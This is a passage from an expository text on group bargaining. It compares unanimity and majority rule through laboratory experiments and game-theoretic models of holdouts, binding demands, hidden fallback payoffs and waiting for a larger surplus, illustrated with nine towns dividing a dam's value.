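The first two rows differ mainly in how much a failed round cost. Students who stood to lose half the money did not agree much more readily than students who stood to lose a tenth. With three members and majority rule, 88 per cent of proposals passed in one case and 87 per cent in the other, which Miller and Vanberg found somewhat surprising. An earlier experiment that they review did find more failures when waiting cost nothing, but a group can't count on higher stakes to make its members agree more readily.

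On these figures, unanimity in the 2013 experiment costs about 53 pence per group, or 18 pence per student, which is small compared with the risk of exclusion. If 78 per cent of proposals under majority rule leave out one of three members, a student has roughly a one in four chance of going home with only the £4 fee. Most people who dislike risk would pay 18 pence to avoid that. In the group-size experiment, unanimity costs each member of a group of three more, at 57 pence, and the protection is worth less because only 30 per cent of the majority-rule proposals in those groups gave a member nothing. Many others gave the member outside the majority a small amount.

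The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful, though. Baranski and Morton found that after a disagreement people retaliate against the failed proposer and those who supported the proposal. That result is for majority rule, but it shows that a second round is not just a repeat of the first. Testing the assumption requires an experiment that follows groups until they agree.

### When anyone can make an offer at any time

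Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, ran an experiment with 105 participants in Vienna, mainly to find out whether the earlier results depended on the bargaining procedure. Delay might occur because a randomly drawn proposer has an advantage that the others consider unfair. In that case, the delay would disappear if no one had that advantage.

They therefore had players bargain without taking turns. Groups of three divided €30, and each player saw a triangle of dots on the screen, one for every possible division. A player proposed a division by clicking on its dot and accepted another player's proposal by clicking on the same dot. The game ended when enough players, two under majority rule or three under unanimity, had stayed on one dot for five seconds. A tenth of the money disappeared every ten seconds, so each ten-second interval served as a round.

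Agreement still took longer under unanimity, at an average of 24 seconds compared with 8 under majority rule. It came after the first ten seconds in 46 per cent of unanimity games and 25 per cent of majority games. Groups lost 15 per cent of the surplus under unanimity and 4 per cent under majority rule. Tremewan and Vanberg found this difference significant at the 5 per cent level. They tested it on averages from 13 separate pools of players who never met outside their pool, which is more cautious than counting every game. Losses fell only slightly with practice, to 13 per cent under unanimity and 3 per cent under majority rule over the last six of the twelve games.

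With these delay rates, the constant-failure formula gives losses of 3 per cent under majority rule and 8 per cent under unanimity. The majority figure is close to the true loss, but the unanimity figure is only about half the true loss, because groups that didn't agree early tended to keep failing to agree. After 20 seconds, 34 per cent of unanimity games were still going, compared with 7 per cent of majority games. If the Oxford groups had behaved the same way, they would have kept less than 95.9 per cent under unanimity, and the protection would have cost each student more than 18 pence.

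The delay looks especially wasteful because in 90 per cent of the unanimity games the players settled on an equal three-way split, which any of them could have proposed in the first second. Tremewan and Vanberg found that under unanimity, players who clicked more often on divisions giving themselves over a third earned less on average. In one game, after nearly two minutes, a player suggested that the other two split what remained, and all three agreed.

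Exclusion also persisted under the new procedure. Under majority rule, two players shared everything in 72 per cent of games. As in Oxford, this outcome became more common with practice, rising from 37 per cent in the first game to 84 per cent in the last.

The proposer's advantage disappeared. Half of all majority games ended in an equal split between two players. When the final division was unequal, the player who had first clicked on it usually got less than one of the others. Tremewan and Vanberg suggest that this happens because players compete to get into the coalition. Once two players have provisionally agreed on half each, the third can break in only by offering one of them more than half. The proposer's large share in the stationary equilibrium therefore seems to depend on a rule against counteroffers. A group worried about that share can change who may propose, and when, without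 changing how many must agree.

### When members can talk

These players could not talk to one another. Miller and Vanberg saw this as a limitation, since real bargaining includes conversation and lobbying. They expected that letting people state their demands first might cause even more delay under unanimity.

Free conversation had the opposite effect. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, had groups of five students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divide 250 tokens under majority rule. Each failed round reduced the tokens by a fifth. In some sessions the students played in silence. In others, they could message the whole group or any member privately from when the computer named a proposer until that person submitted a plan. Agranov and Tergiman used the same design with unanimity in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (2018).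 The table covers the last five of 15 games. The proposer's share is the average in plans that passed in the first round.

| | First proposals that failed | Proposer's share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, silent | 13% | 110 tokens | 170 |
| Majority, with talk | 15% | 144 tokens | 170 |
| Unanimity, silent | 44% | 64 tokens | 90 |
| Unanimity, with talk | 7% | 50 tokens | 90 |

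Without communication, unanimity did much worse than majority rule, and it got worse with experience. In the first game, 44 per cent of proposals were exact equal splits and only 6 per cent of proposals failed. By the last five games, equal splits had fallen to 7.5 per cent of proposals, the average proposer was asking for 68 tokens instead of 57, and nearly half of first proposals failed. Groups lost 15 per cent of the surplus. The constant-failure formula gives 14 per cent, so it is more accurate here than it was for the Vienna groups.

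The failures almost disappeared when groups could talk. These groups kept 99 per cent of the surplus, and 88 per cent of their first proposals gave everyone exactly 50 tokens. In the last five games, no group, whether or not it could talk, rejected an equal split in the first round.

The messages help explain why talk had such different effects under the two rules. Under unanimity, students wrote mostly to the whole group. In the last five games, 80 per cent of the conversations about the game included an appeal to fairness, while in 21 per cent somebody asked for a particular share for themselves. Splitting equally soon became a habit. Some proposers submitted a plan before anyone had written anything, and more than 80 per cent of those plans were also equal splits.

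Agranov and Tergiman found that when talk was allowed under majority rule, responders competed for a place in the majority by writing privately to the proposer and naming the number of tokens they would accept for their vote. A responder who asked for 50 tokens could lose out to one who asked for 40. In the last five games, 93 per cent of conversations contained at least one such request, and fewer than 10 per cent of the messages about these amounts went to the whole group. Appeals to fairness were rare. With talk, the proposer's share rose by about 30 per cent, and 90 per cent of the plans that passed at once gave the two members outside the majority little or nothing, compared with 78 per cent without talk.

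Talking made the difference, and more practice did not have the same effect. When a separate set of students played 30 silent games under majority rule instead of 15, proposers still averaged about 105 tokens.

For groups that can talk freely, these results weaken the usual argument for majority rule, that it is faster. Among silent groups, first proposals failed 31 percentage points more often under unanimity. Among talking groups, they failed slightly less often under unanimity (7 per cent, against 15 per cent under majority rule), though the difference is too small to be reliable, especially as the figures come from separate experiments. In talking groups, unanimity led to equal shares with no apparent extra delay, and shares were less equal under majority rule.

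That conclusion holds for easy cases. The five students were in identical positions, so an equal split was the obvious fair choice, and each knew exactly what the others stood to gain. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) compares the two rules without that shared knowledge. The students also lost nothing by talking, while in real negotiations the opportunity may disappear as the parties discuss it.

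In the experiment in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), groups could talk after the computer selected a proposer and before the proposal was made, but every second raised the probability that the game would break down, ending without a proposal. Each player would then receive a disagreement payoff, and these payoffs added up to less than the surplus. When the disagreement payoffs were equal, groups under unanimity talked no longer and broke down no more often than groups under majority rule. When the payoffs differed, groups under unanimity talked for longer and broke down more often.

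A likely reason is that unequal fallbacks give the players more than one fair division to argue for. In the Bilbao games with disagreement payoffs of 0, 20 and 40, the player with 0 could argue for equal totals of about 33 tokens each. The player with 40 would get more from no agreement than from that split, and could argue that everyone should gain the same amount over their fallback. Five identical students can settle the division by appealing to fairness, but here both players can make that appeal, and under unanimity both have a veto. The nine towns would face the same difficulty if the dam shut down mills that some of them already depend on.

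## Why members hold out when each has a veto

When the proposer knows the smallest share each responder will accept, a responder gains nothing by refusing that share. A responder can gain by holding out only if it raises this minimum or makes the proposer overestimate it. A town can raise its minimum by binding itself before the vote to reject smaller offers. It can make the minimum look higher by hiding how well it would do without the dam.

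### Demands that bind

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. A government might make public statements that stir up opinion at home until it cannot concede, or send a delegate who can accept only certain terms. If a mayor has promised voters at least 30 units from the dam and would lose office for signing for less, the other towns must give the mayor's town 30 or do without its vote.

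But every town can try this, and the attempt sometimes fails. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) added both features to Baron and Ferejohn's game. At the start of each round, all members simultaneously declare a minimum share. Each declaration binds with probability ρ, independently of the others. A member whose demand binds must vote against any plan that gives it less, even if it is the proposer. A member whose demand does not bind may accept any plan. Everyone sees which demands bind, a member chosen by lottery proposes a plan, and the members vote. If the plan fails, the surplus shrinks and all members make new demands.

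A member's demand fails when something gives the member an excuse to back down. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of a country that bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per head. If new evidence shows that these emissions are higher than it thought, its negotiators have more room to compromise.

Suppose three towns must all agree on how to divide 330 units, with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. Let v be the share of the surplus each town expects at the start of a round. A free responder accepts its continuation value, δv. The largest demand that can succeed is therefore 1 − 2δv, which leaves δv for each of the other two towns.

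If all three towns demand that much, a plan can pass only when at most one demand binds. The probability of this is

a = (1 − ρ)³ + 3ρ(1 − ρ)² = (1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ),

which is one half when ρ = 0.5. The failure rate is the same in every round, so the constant-failure formula is exact here, and each town expects a third of what survives:

v = (1/3) × a / (1 − δ(1 − a)).

The towns keep 300 of the 330 units of surplus, or 91 per cent, and each expects 100. A free responder accepts 90, so each town demands 150.

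No town can do better by changing its demand from 150. If a town asks for more and the demand binds, even two free neighbours will refuse, so the town gives up its chance of 150. Asking for a little less doesn't help either. When one neighbour's demand also binds, that neighbour needs 150 and the free one needs 90, which leaves 90 for the town. The town would have to cut its demand to 90 to make a deal possible, and waiting is already worth 90 to it.

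A town gets 105 units on average if its demand binds and 95 if its demand fails, so each town is right to hope that its own demand binds. But if no town made demands, each would get 110 on average.

If demands bind more reliably, the loss is much larger. With ρ = 0.9, a round succeeds only 2.8 per cent of the time and 22 per cent of the surplus remains. Each town demands 286 of the 330 units and would leave 22 to each of the others. The winner then gets 87 per cent of the final division, more than the 70 per cent a proposer keeps under majority rule with the same discount factor.

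### When moderate demands can survive

This aggressive equilibrium exists under unanimity for all values of ρ and δ. An efficient equilibrium, in which the first offer always passes, exists only if ρ is high enough.

Suppose each of the three towns demands an equal share, 110 units. These demands are compatible even if all of them bind. Each responder whose demand does not bind accepts 99, which leaves an extra 11 units for the proposer. A town might try to take those 11 units by demanding 121.

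If the higher demand binds, the town gains 11 when it is a responder and at least one neighbour is free, which happens with probability (2/3)(1 − ρ²). It loses 11 when both neighbours' demands bind, with probability ρ², because the round then fails and the town has to settle for a prospect worth 99. Equal demands are therefore stable only if

ρ² ≥ (2/3)(1 − ρ²), or ρ ≥ √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

With ρ = 0.5, the greedy town gains half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the equal split does not hold. With ρ = 0.9, it gains 13 per cent of the time and loses 81 per cent, so no town tries to get more than an equal share. Demands that bind reliably thus make moderation safer, but they also do more damage if the group ends up in the aggressive equilibrium.

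For n members, Miettinen and Vanberg show that the condition is

ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

The required probability is about 0.91 for nine members and 0.97 for 27, the number of states in the European Union. In a larger group, somebody's demand is more likely to fail, so asking for extra is more tempting. Below the required probability, every stationary equilibrium involves some delay, including those in which members make different demands.

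In the most aggressive equilibrium with nine towns, each town begins the first round by demanding 78 of the 90 units from the dam, which would leave 1.5 for each of the other eight. The towns can agree only when at least eight demands fail in the same round. With ρ = 0.5, this happens once in 51 rounds on average, and only 17 per cent of the surplus survives.

That figure is a worst case. Miettinen and Vanberg concentrate on the most aggressive and the efficient equilibria, but there are others in between. For example, each of the nine towns might demand 12.3 units, and a plan would pass whenever at least five demands failed. With ρ = 0.5, this happens in half of all rounds. A town that demanded more would lose more from the additional failed rounds than it gained from a larger share, so this is also an equilibrium. It preserves 91 per cent of the surplus.

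The table shows the results of the same test for other cases, all with δ = 0.9. "Mildest" means the least wasteful stationary equilibrium in which all members make the same demand.

| Members | Probability that a demand binds | Rounds that succeed, most aggressive | Surplus kept, most aggressive | Surplus kept, mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.8% | 22% | 100% |
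| 9 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 17% | 91% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 12 million | almost none | 94% |

The model does not determine which equilibrium a group will reach. In the model, a large group in which every member has a veto will probably lose something to incompatible demands and could lose nearly everything. With δ = 0.9, the loss is small in some equilibria even when demands bind reliably, but it is small in every equilibrium only if demands rarely bind. At ρ = 0.1, three members keep 99.7 per cent even in the most aggressive equilibrium.

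### Why eight votes out of nine remove the delay

Miettinen and Vanberg prove that any threshold below unanimity eliminates this kind of delay. Under an eight-of-nine rule, a proposer needs votes from only seven of the eight other members, so it can leave one out.

Suppose each of the nine towns demands 11 units, and all the demands bind. The proposer meets the demands of seven of the other eight towns and leaves one out. Since the demands are equal, each of the eight has a one-in-eight chance of getting nothing. A town that demanded 10.9 instead would give up a tenth of a unit and be certain to be included. The other towns can undercut it in turn, until demands fall to the continuation value, 9 units.

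Under unanimity, the same town gains nothing by asking for slightly less, because every coalition already includes it and it has no competitor to displace.

Under the eight-of-nine rule, the first offer therefore passes, and the division is the same as in Baron and Ferejohn's original game. The proposer keeps 27 units, seven towns get 9 each and one gets nothing. Before the lottery, each town expects 10 units and has a one-in-nine chance of getting nothing. Under unanimity with ρ = 0.5, each town expects 9.1 units in the mildest equilibrium and 1.7 in the most aggressive.

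The sudden change between nine votes and eight depends on how easily members can undercut one another. A very small concession guarantees a town a place among the proposer's partners only if the proposer always picks those who demand the least. The students in Bilbao tended to leave out the responder who demanded more, but about a third of their proposals under majority rule gave something to both responders. If proposers are generous to members who demand a lot, those members have less reason to lower their demands.

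The proof also assumes that members act separately. If two of the nine towns make a joint demand and refuse to sign without each other, they can block a plan that needs eight signatures. The proposer could leave both out only if the threshold were seven or lower. How far a group should lower its threshold in practice therefore depends on which members are likely to act together.

### Testing the assumptions

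Demands in this model last for only one round, because Miettinen and Vanberg found that demands that carried over would make the game intractable for large groups. They also considered very short rounds, with each demand still having the same chance of failing over a given period. Members are then unlikely to find an excuse within a single round, so ρ approaches 1 and the efficient equilibrium always exists. The most aggressive equilibrium also exists, but its value falls to zero because nearly all the demands would have to fail at the same instant.

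In another equilibrium, the group waits for one demand to fail. If each demand fails at an average rate of λ a year and delay shrinks the surplus at a rate of r a year, a group of n members keeps nλ/(nλ + r) of the surplus. If λ is 1 and r is 0.1, nine towns wait about six weeks on average and keep 98.9 per cent, while three towns wait four months and keep 96.8 per cent. The larger group loses less because the first failure comes sooner.

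More frequent meetings may therefore help, but only if members coordinate on moderate demands. Miettinen and Vanberg themselves doubt that members could renew their demands ever faster. A mayor, for example, can't make a new election promise every hour. If an old promise still binds at the next meeting, holding that meeting sooner achieves little.

The model also assumes that each demand fails independently at random, but real excuses often have a common cause. A flood might persuade voters in all nine towns that their mayors should sign quickly. If one such event released all the towns together in half of all rounds, a plan could pass in half of them, compared with one in 51 when the failures are independent. On the other hand, a government that can choose how firmly to bind itself may make its demand harder to escape, and the model leaves out that choice.

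Everyone can also see which demands are binding, so the proposer doesn't mistakenly offer too little to a town that cannot accept it. In practice, a mayor who could still accept less has good reason to deny it, so some rounds would fail because the proposer guessed wrong.

The size of the loss also depends on whether a member's demand keeps its force when that member becomes the proposer. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the model, assumes that it does not. Three members who make the most aggressive demands then keep 97 per cent of the surplus instead of 91 at ρ = 0.5, and 70 per cent instead of 22 at ρ = 0.9. Nine such members keep 27 per cent instead of 17 at ρ = 0.5. Unanimity causes delay in both versions, but the figures are too sensitive to this assumption to serve as forecasts.

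Having members declare their demands one after another wouldn't solve the problem, because with three members an efficient equilibrium still requires ρ to be high enough. Making demands costly might not help either. Miettinen and Vanberg cite Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), who study bargaining between two parties and find that a small cost of commitment can make deadlock considerably more likely.

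Miettinen and Vanberg cite organisations that decide by consensus as evidence from outside the theory. The World Trade Organization's Doha round stalled after its membership grew, and the European Union has struggled to decide sensitive questions since it enlarged in 2004. Turkey's public demands during Finland and Sweden's applications to join NATO also look like attempts to win concessions by taking a fixed position. These cases fit the model, but they don't test it. New members also brought new interests, so some blocked agreements may have offered no gain to the members who blocked them.

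### Hiding a poor disagreement payoff

A member that cannot bind itself can still hold out by pretending not to need the agreement. Saying so may achieve little. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) raises the question of why the other side should respond to a claim it cannot verify. A vote against the proposal is more persuasive because it may end the talks, and a member with a good disagreement payoff has less to lose if they end.

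Piazolo and Vanberg studied this with one permanent proposer, two responders and at most two rounds. The proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum, and both responders vote at the same time. Majority rule requires a yes from one responder, and unanimity requires a yes from both. If the first proposal fails, talks continue to a second round with probability δ and otherwise break down. If the second proposal fails, talks end.

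If bargaining breaks down, the proposer gets nothing and each responder gets its disagreement payoff, which is either low or high with equal probability. Only that responder knows which it is. Even two high payoffs add up to less than the sum on offer, so agreement always creates a surplus.

Suppose there are 100 tokens, the low payoff is 10, the high payoff is 40, and talks continue half the time. Under unanimity, a proposer who could see the payoffs could buy a low responder's vote for 10 tokens. A proposer who can't see them may take a no vote as a sign of a high payoff and offer 40 in the second round, so a low responder may do better by voting no.

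If one responder votes no, the proposal fails whatever the other does. A yes vote from the other would only show the proposer that this responder will settle for less, so a responder who expects the other to vote no has a strong reason to vote no as well.

The proposer can weaken this incentive by making one vote certain. In the equilibrium that Piazolo and Vanberg select, the proposer offers 40 tokens to one responder, who accepts regardless of its payoff. The proposer offers 17.5 to the other, who now decides the outcome and accepts only if its payoff is low.

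The figure of 17.5 is what a low responder can expect from refusing. Half the time, talks break down and it gets 10. Otherwise, the proposer, now convinced that the responder who refused has a high payoff, offers it 40 and offers the other responder only 10. The other responder accepts 10 half the time, so the second round is worth an average of (40 + 10)/2 = 25 to the one who refused. Refusing is therefore worth (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5.

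A low responder gets 7.5 tokens more than its disagreement payoff in return for revealing that the payoff is low. It doesn't bluff in this equilibrium. When the first proposal fails, the responder who refused has a disagreement payoff of 40, so accepting 17.5 would leave it worse off. That responder isn't a holdout by the definition used here. But because responders could bluff, the proposer still has to offer more for their votes, and may risk a refusal instead of paying both enough to be sure of agreement.

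In this example, the first proposal fails half the time, and 37.5 per cent of negotiations end in breakdown. Agreement would create an average surplus of 50 tokens, because the two disagreement payoffs add up to 50 on average. Breakdowns destroy 11.25 of those tokens, or 22.5 per cent of the surplus.

### Why the bluff fails under majority rule

Under majority rule, the proposer responds to a refusal by turning to the other responder. The proposer first offers 20 tokens to one responder and nothing to the other, and this proposal always passes. The responder offered 20 accepts even if its disagreement payoff is 40. If it refused, talks would break down half the time and it would get 40. The other half of the time, the proposer would buy the other responder's vote for 40 and the refuser would get nothing. A reputation for having a high disagreement payoff makes a responder less likely to receive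 the second offer.

The table shows how many tokens the proposer must offer to be certain of a responder's vote. The low and high payoffs are still 10 and 40. For a low responder under unanimity, the figures apply when the other responder is sure to accept.

| Probability that talks continue | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, low payoff | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Majority, high payoff | 30 | 20 | 10 |
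| Unanimity, low payoff | 13.75 | 17.5 | 21.25 |
| Unanimity, high payoff | 40 | 40 | 40 |

As a second round becomes more likely, the proposer has to offer a low responder more to win their vote under unanimity, but less under majority rule. This is because a responder who refuses may get a better offer in the second round under unanimity, whereas under majority rule the proposer can punish the refusal by excluding them.

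The lower prices under majority rule harm the responders. The excluded responder gets no share of the surplus and loses its disagreement payoff, which the agreement replaces. If that payoff is what the responder has now, the loss is expropriation. Piazolo and Vanberg find that responders with high payoffs always prefer unanimity, and that those with low payoffs usually do. In the example, a responder with a payoff of 40 expects 40 tokens under unanimity and only 10 under majority rule, where it has an even chance of getting 20 or nothing.

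Private information doesn't always cause delay under unanimity. If the high payoff were 30 tokens instead of 40, the proposer would offer 30 to both responders and reach agreement at once. Offering one of them 20 would save 10 tokens, but that proposal would fail half the time, and the talks might then end. With a surplus of 100 tokens, the proposer risks a lower offer only if the difference between the high and low payoffs is more than a third of the surplus left after subtracting two low payoffs. If the low payoff is 10, the difference must be more than about 26.7 tokens.

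*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* shows that under certain conditions, such as independent disagreement payoffs, a procedure that always reaches agreement cannot make a player's expected payoff depend on its true disagreement payoff. The proof is for two people, but the two outcomes above illustrate the same tradeoff. When the proposer offers 30 to everyone, agreement is certain, but a responder gets 30 whether its alternative is worth 10 or 30. When the high payoff is 40, responders with better alternatives get more, but some negotiations break down. A group that wants its agreements to reflect members' hidden alternatives should therefore expect some talks to fail.

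Unanimity can be the safer choice when talks almost always end after one failure. A proposer under majority rule may then offer both responders a low amount and hope that at least one accepts, which happens three times out of four. A similar gamble under unanimity works at most half the time, so the proposer may instead offer both responders enough to be sure they accept. But this exception is narrow. With a low payoff of 5 tokens, the high payoff must be between 32.5 and 35, and talks must continue after a failure less than about 7 per cent of the time.

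A more serious limitation is that many first offers in this game have several equilibria. Piazolo and Vanberg generally select the one most likely to produce agreement, arguing that the proposer could announce its plans for the second round and the responders would believe it. The low prices under majority rule depend on that belief. A responder who doubts that the proposer will turn to someone else has less reason to accept 20.

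The game also has only three players, two possible payoffs and one permanent proposer. Piazolo and Vanberg warn that a larger version may be intractable. *The “German Vote” and its consequences* (Piazolo, 2024) studies a variant in which only one responder has private information. That responder still gains from voting no under unanimity, and how much it gains depends on how reliable the other responder is.

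### What happened when people played

In a companion experiment published in 2025, Piazolo and Vanberg had people play a two-round game of this kind, with private disagreement payoffs and a chance of breakdown between rounds. The proposer needed one responder's vote in one treatment and both responders' votes in the other.

The experiment confirmed that responders have a signalling incentive to vote no under unanimity, and agreement was less likely than under majority rule. The results under majority rule were mixed and didn't fully match the theory, which predicts that responders will fear being excluded if they vote no.

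The evidence is therefore stronger that a veto encourages members to hold out than that majority rule reliably discourages them. This also affects the case for eight of nine, because Miettinen and Vanberg's result depends on members lowering their demands to avoid exclusion. Their model has had no comparable test, so its prediction that delay disappears completely just below unanimity remains theoretical.

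Neither mechanism explains all refusals. In Miller and Vanberg's 2013 experiment, students refused small offers more often under unanimity even though they had no way to bind themselves and everybody knew the payoffs. Some may have thought the offers unfair.

### Telling the two kinds of holdout apart

Someone watching a negotiation sees only that a member has voted no. The two models suggest several ways to find out why.

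The most direct way to find out why a member is refusing is to check its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose a town claims that its mills earn so much that it hardly needs the dam. If the towns agree to let an independent auditor examine the mills' accounts, a town that was exaggerating loses its reason to vote no. A town whose mayor has promised the voters 30 units will keep refusing, because everyone already knew what it would lose without the dam. If the audit confirms the claim and the town would be worse off under the plan, it isn't holding out, and the proposer should offer more.

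The timing of the demand is also informative. A binding demand can influence the offer only if the other members know about it before the proposal. It should also name a minimum and be backed by something that makes retreat difficult, such as a public promise or a delegate's written instructions. A member that is hiding its payoff doesn't need to name a figure. It may prefer to keep refusing and see how far the offers rise.

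Members may also stop refusing for different reasons. A member with a binding demand gives way when it finds an excuse to drop the demand, and may then accept much less. In the three-town example, a town that had insisted on 150 units would accept 90 once it was free of its demand. A member that is concealing its payoff gives way when the offer becomes good enough or another refusal becomes too risky. If a town accepts an offer it rejected last month, and the only change is a new engineering report that its mayor can show to the voters, a binding demand is the more likely explanation.

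None of these signs is conclusive. A mayor might make a public promise partly to commit the town to its position and partly to persuade the neighbours that the town is in no hurry. An audit would remove the second reason, but the promise would still stand. The town would also need an acceptable excuse for backing down, or the group would need a rule that let it proceed without that town's vote.

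## When waiting is worth more than a quick agreement

In the bargaining described so far, delay could only be wasteful, because each failed round shrank the surplus or risked ending the talks. But the nine towns might sometimes do better to wait. If the dam's value depends on the price of electricity, a project worth 90 units today may be worth 180 next year. Similarly, creditors of a bankrupt company may learn during the talks that it is worth more than they thought. In such cases, a rule that produces quick agreement can waste more than one that allows delay.

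In papers published in 1995 and 1998, Merlo and Wilson studied bargaining under unanimity over a surplus that rises and falls at random. They found that members sometimes let rounds go by without agreeing. This delay is efficient because members wait only when the surplus they can expect later, discounted for the delay, is larger than the current one. In *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (2002), Eraslan and Merlo extended the analysis to other voting thresholds and found that a group that doesn't need every member's vote may agree too soon.

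### Why a majority settles early

Suppose three members have $24 to divide. The proposer can offer a division or pass. If the round ends without agreement, the talks have a one-in-five chance of ending with nothing for anyone, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8. Otherwise, a coin toss sets the next surplus at $24 or $48. The same happens after every later failure.

Let V be the total that the members expect at the start of a later round, before the coin toss, if they hold out for $48. Half the time they get it. The other half, they pass again and are left with 0.8V. So

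V = ½ × 48 + ½ × 0.8V,

which gives V = 40. In the first round, waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 40 = $32, or $8 more than settling.

Under majority rule the members settle anyway. The next surplus averages $36, or $12 per member, so if each member expects the group to accept whatever comes up, the continuation value is 0.8 × $12 = $9.60. The proposer offers one partner $9.60 and keeps $14.40, which is more than the $9.60 it would expect from passing. The partner accepts, and the third member gets nothing.

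The result is the same if everyone expects the group to wait. Each member's continuation value rises to $10.67, a third of $32, but the proposer can pay one partner that amount and still keep $13.33. Together, they get $24 by settling and could expect only $21.33 by waiting, because the third member would then get a third of the $32 on average. The deal excludes the third member, who would gain from waiting but can't block it.

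Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay the other two $9.60 each and would keep only $4.80, so the proposer waits instead of settling. Once everyone expects to wait, the proposer would keep even less by settling, only $2.67.

In general, a proposer settles when the present surplus is more than q times a member's continuation value. The group gains from settling only when the surplus is more than n times that value. The two conditions are the same only under unanimity, when q equals n.

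If the larger surplus is $96 instead of $48, waiting is worth $64 in total and $21.33 to each member. A proposer who paid even one partner that much would keep only $2.67 of the $24, so both rules should lead the group to wait.

For three members with these odds, waiting is worthwhile if the larger surplus is more than $36. Under majority rule, the group always settles for $24 if the larger surplus is below $54 and always waits if it is above $66. Between those figures, either outcome can be an equilibrium, depending on what the members expect one another to do.

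Eraslan and Merlo give an example in which three members decide by majority, the surplus is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a failed round reduces the value of later payoffs by only 1 per cent. If the members expect one another to hold out for 2, waiting is worth 1.96 to the group and 1.31 to any two members together, so no proposer would settle for 1. If they expect one another to settle, waiting is worth only 1.49 to the group and 0.99 to any two members, so a proposer will settle for 1. Under unanimity, the only equilibrium is the one in which members hold out for 2.

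More generally, when each round's surplus is an independent random draw, the members' total expected payoff in a stationary equilibrium is provably never lower under unanimity than under any rule that requires fewer votes. This applies to the total, so a particular member may still do better under another rule if some members are more likely to propose than others.

Suppose the dam is worth 90 units now. After each failed round, a coin toss resets its value to either 90 units or some larger amount, and a tenth of that new value is lost to delay. Waiting is then worth more on average than agreeing now if the larger amount is more than 110 units.

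| Rule | Towns always settle for 90 if the larger amount is below | Towns always wait if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 198 | 270 |
| 7 of 9 | 141 | 167 |
| 8 of 9 | 124 | 135 |
| 9 of 9 | 110 | 110 |

If the larger amount were 190 units, waiting would be worth about 155 units to the towns, but five of them would take the 90. An eight-of-nine rule comes much closer to efficient waiting and differs from it only when the larger amount is between 110 and 135.

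### What students did when the surplus could grow

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) ran the three-member game with 288 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. The larger surplus was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others, and in a third set the surplus stayed at $24. Each student played twelve games under one rule, with new partners each time, and earned $12 plus the payoff from one randomly chosen game. Before each decision, members had at least 20 seconds to exchange public or private messages.

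The table shows how often groups passed over the $24, either because the proposer passed or because the proposal failed.

| Larger surplus | Majority, predicted | Majority, observed | Unanimity, predicted | Unanimity, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| $96 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 95% |

Groups waited more often under unanimity in both cases, although the theory predicts a difference only in the first. Once the larger surplus appeared, they took it at least 91 per cent of the time under either rule.

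The extra waiting under unanimity apparently came from students holding out for a larger surplus, not just from the difficulty of getting three votes instead of two. Agranov and colleagues looked at how students voted on equal splits of the $24, which gave everyone $8. When the surplus was fixed, so there was nothing to wait for, 99 per cent of these proposals passed under majority rule and 97 per cent under unanimity. When $48 was possible, the figures were 96 and 57 per cent, and when $96 was possible they were 97 and 35 per cent.

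In the $48 sessions, proposers passed about half the time under both rules, so the difference between the rules came from the voters. They rejected 7 per cent of proposals to divide the $24 under majority rule and 58 per cent under unanimity. The unanimity rule let one patient student stop the group from settling too early, although the same veto also lets a holdout block a good agreement. A single member cast the deciding vote in 47 per cent of the unanimity rejections in these sessions and 74 per cent of those in the $96 sessions.

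The fixed-surplus sessions were less favourable to unanimity. Although these groups could talk, 26 per cent of their proposals failed under unanimity, compared with 8 per cent under majority rule. A quarter of the unanimity proposals gave the three members unequal shares, and more than three quarters of those failed. Agranov and Tergiman had earlier found that conversation almost eliminates failures under unanimity. That result may therefore depend on how quickly a group settles on equal shares.

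More waiting did not always bring more money. In the $48 sessions, groups earned an average of $26.13 under unanimity and $26.50 under majority rule. Agranov and colleagues attribute this to bad luck, since the random draw ended 30 per cent of the unanimity games and 15 per cent of the majority games. But groups that wait more often will lose more games this way even with average luck. If each failed round had ended the game exactly one time in five, groups behaving the same way would have earned about $28.90 under unanimity and $27.20 under majority rule. Unanimity's advantage would have been small partly because the majority groups already waited more than half the time.

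In the $96 sessions, unanimity had a clear advantage, with average earnings of $56.25 per group compared with $47.13.

### Caution, fair shares and talk

Compared with the theory's predictions, the majority groups waited too often for $48 and not often enough for $96. Agranov and colleagues attribute the reluctance to wait for $96 to risk aversion. Everyone who waits risks losing everything if the game ends, and under majority rule a member also risks being left out of the later agreement.

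Agranov and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk by letting them bet part of $2 at favourable odds. The median student bet half, which suggests moderate caution. But when the researchers put this degree of caution into the model, it still predicted that groups would always wait for $96 under majority rule. So moderate caution doesn't explain why groups settled for $24 in more than a quarter of cases. Some students may have been much more cautious, or may have overestimated the risk of exclusion.

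Fair offers help explain the first result. In the $48 majority sessions, 43 per cent of agreements on the smaller surplus and 61 per cent on the larger one gave something to all three members, usually in equal shares. Agranov and colleagues argue that this sharing made waiting safer. It also made settling less profitable for some proposers. A proposer who intends to divide $24 equally gets $8 rather than the $14.40 the theory predicts, and waiting is worth more than $8.

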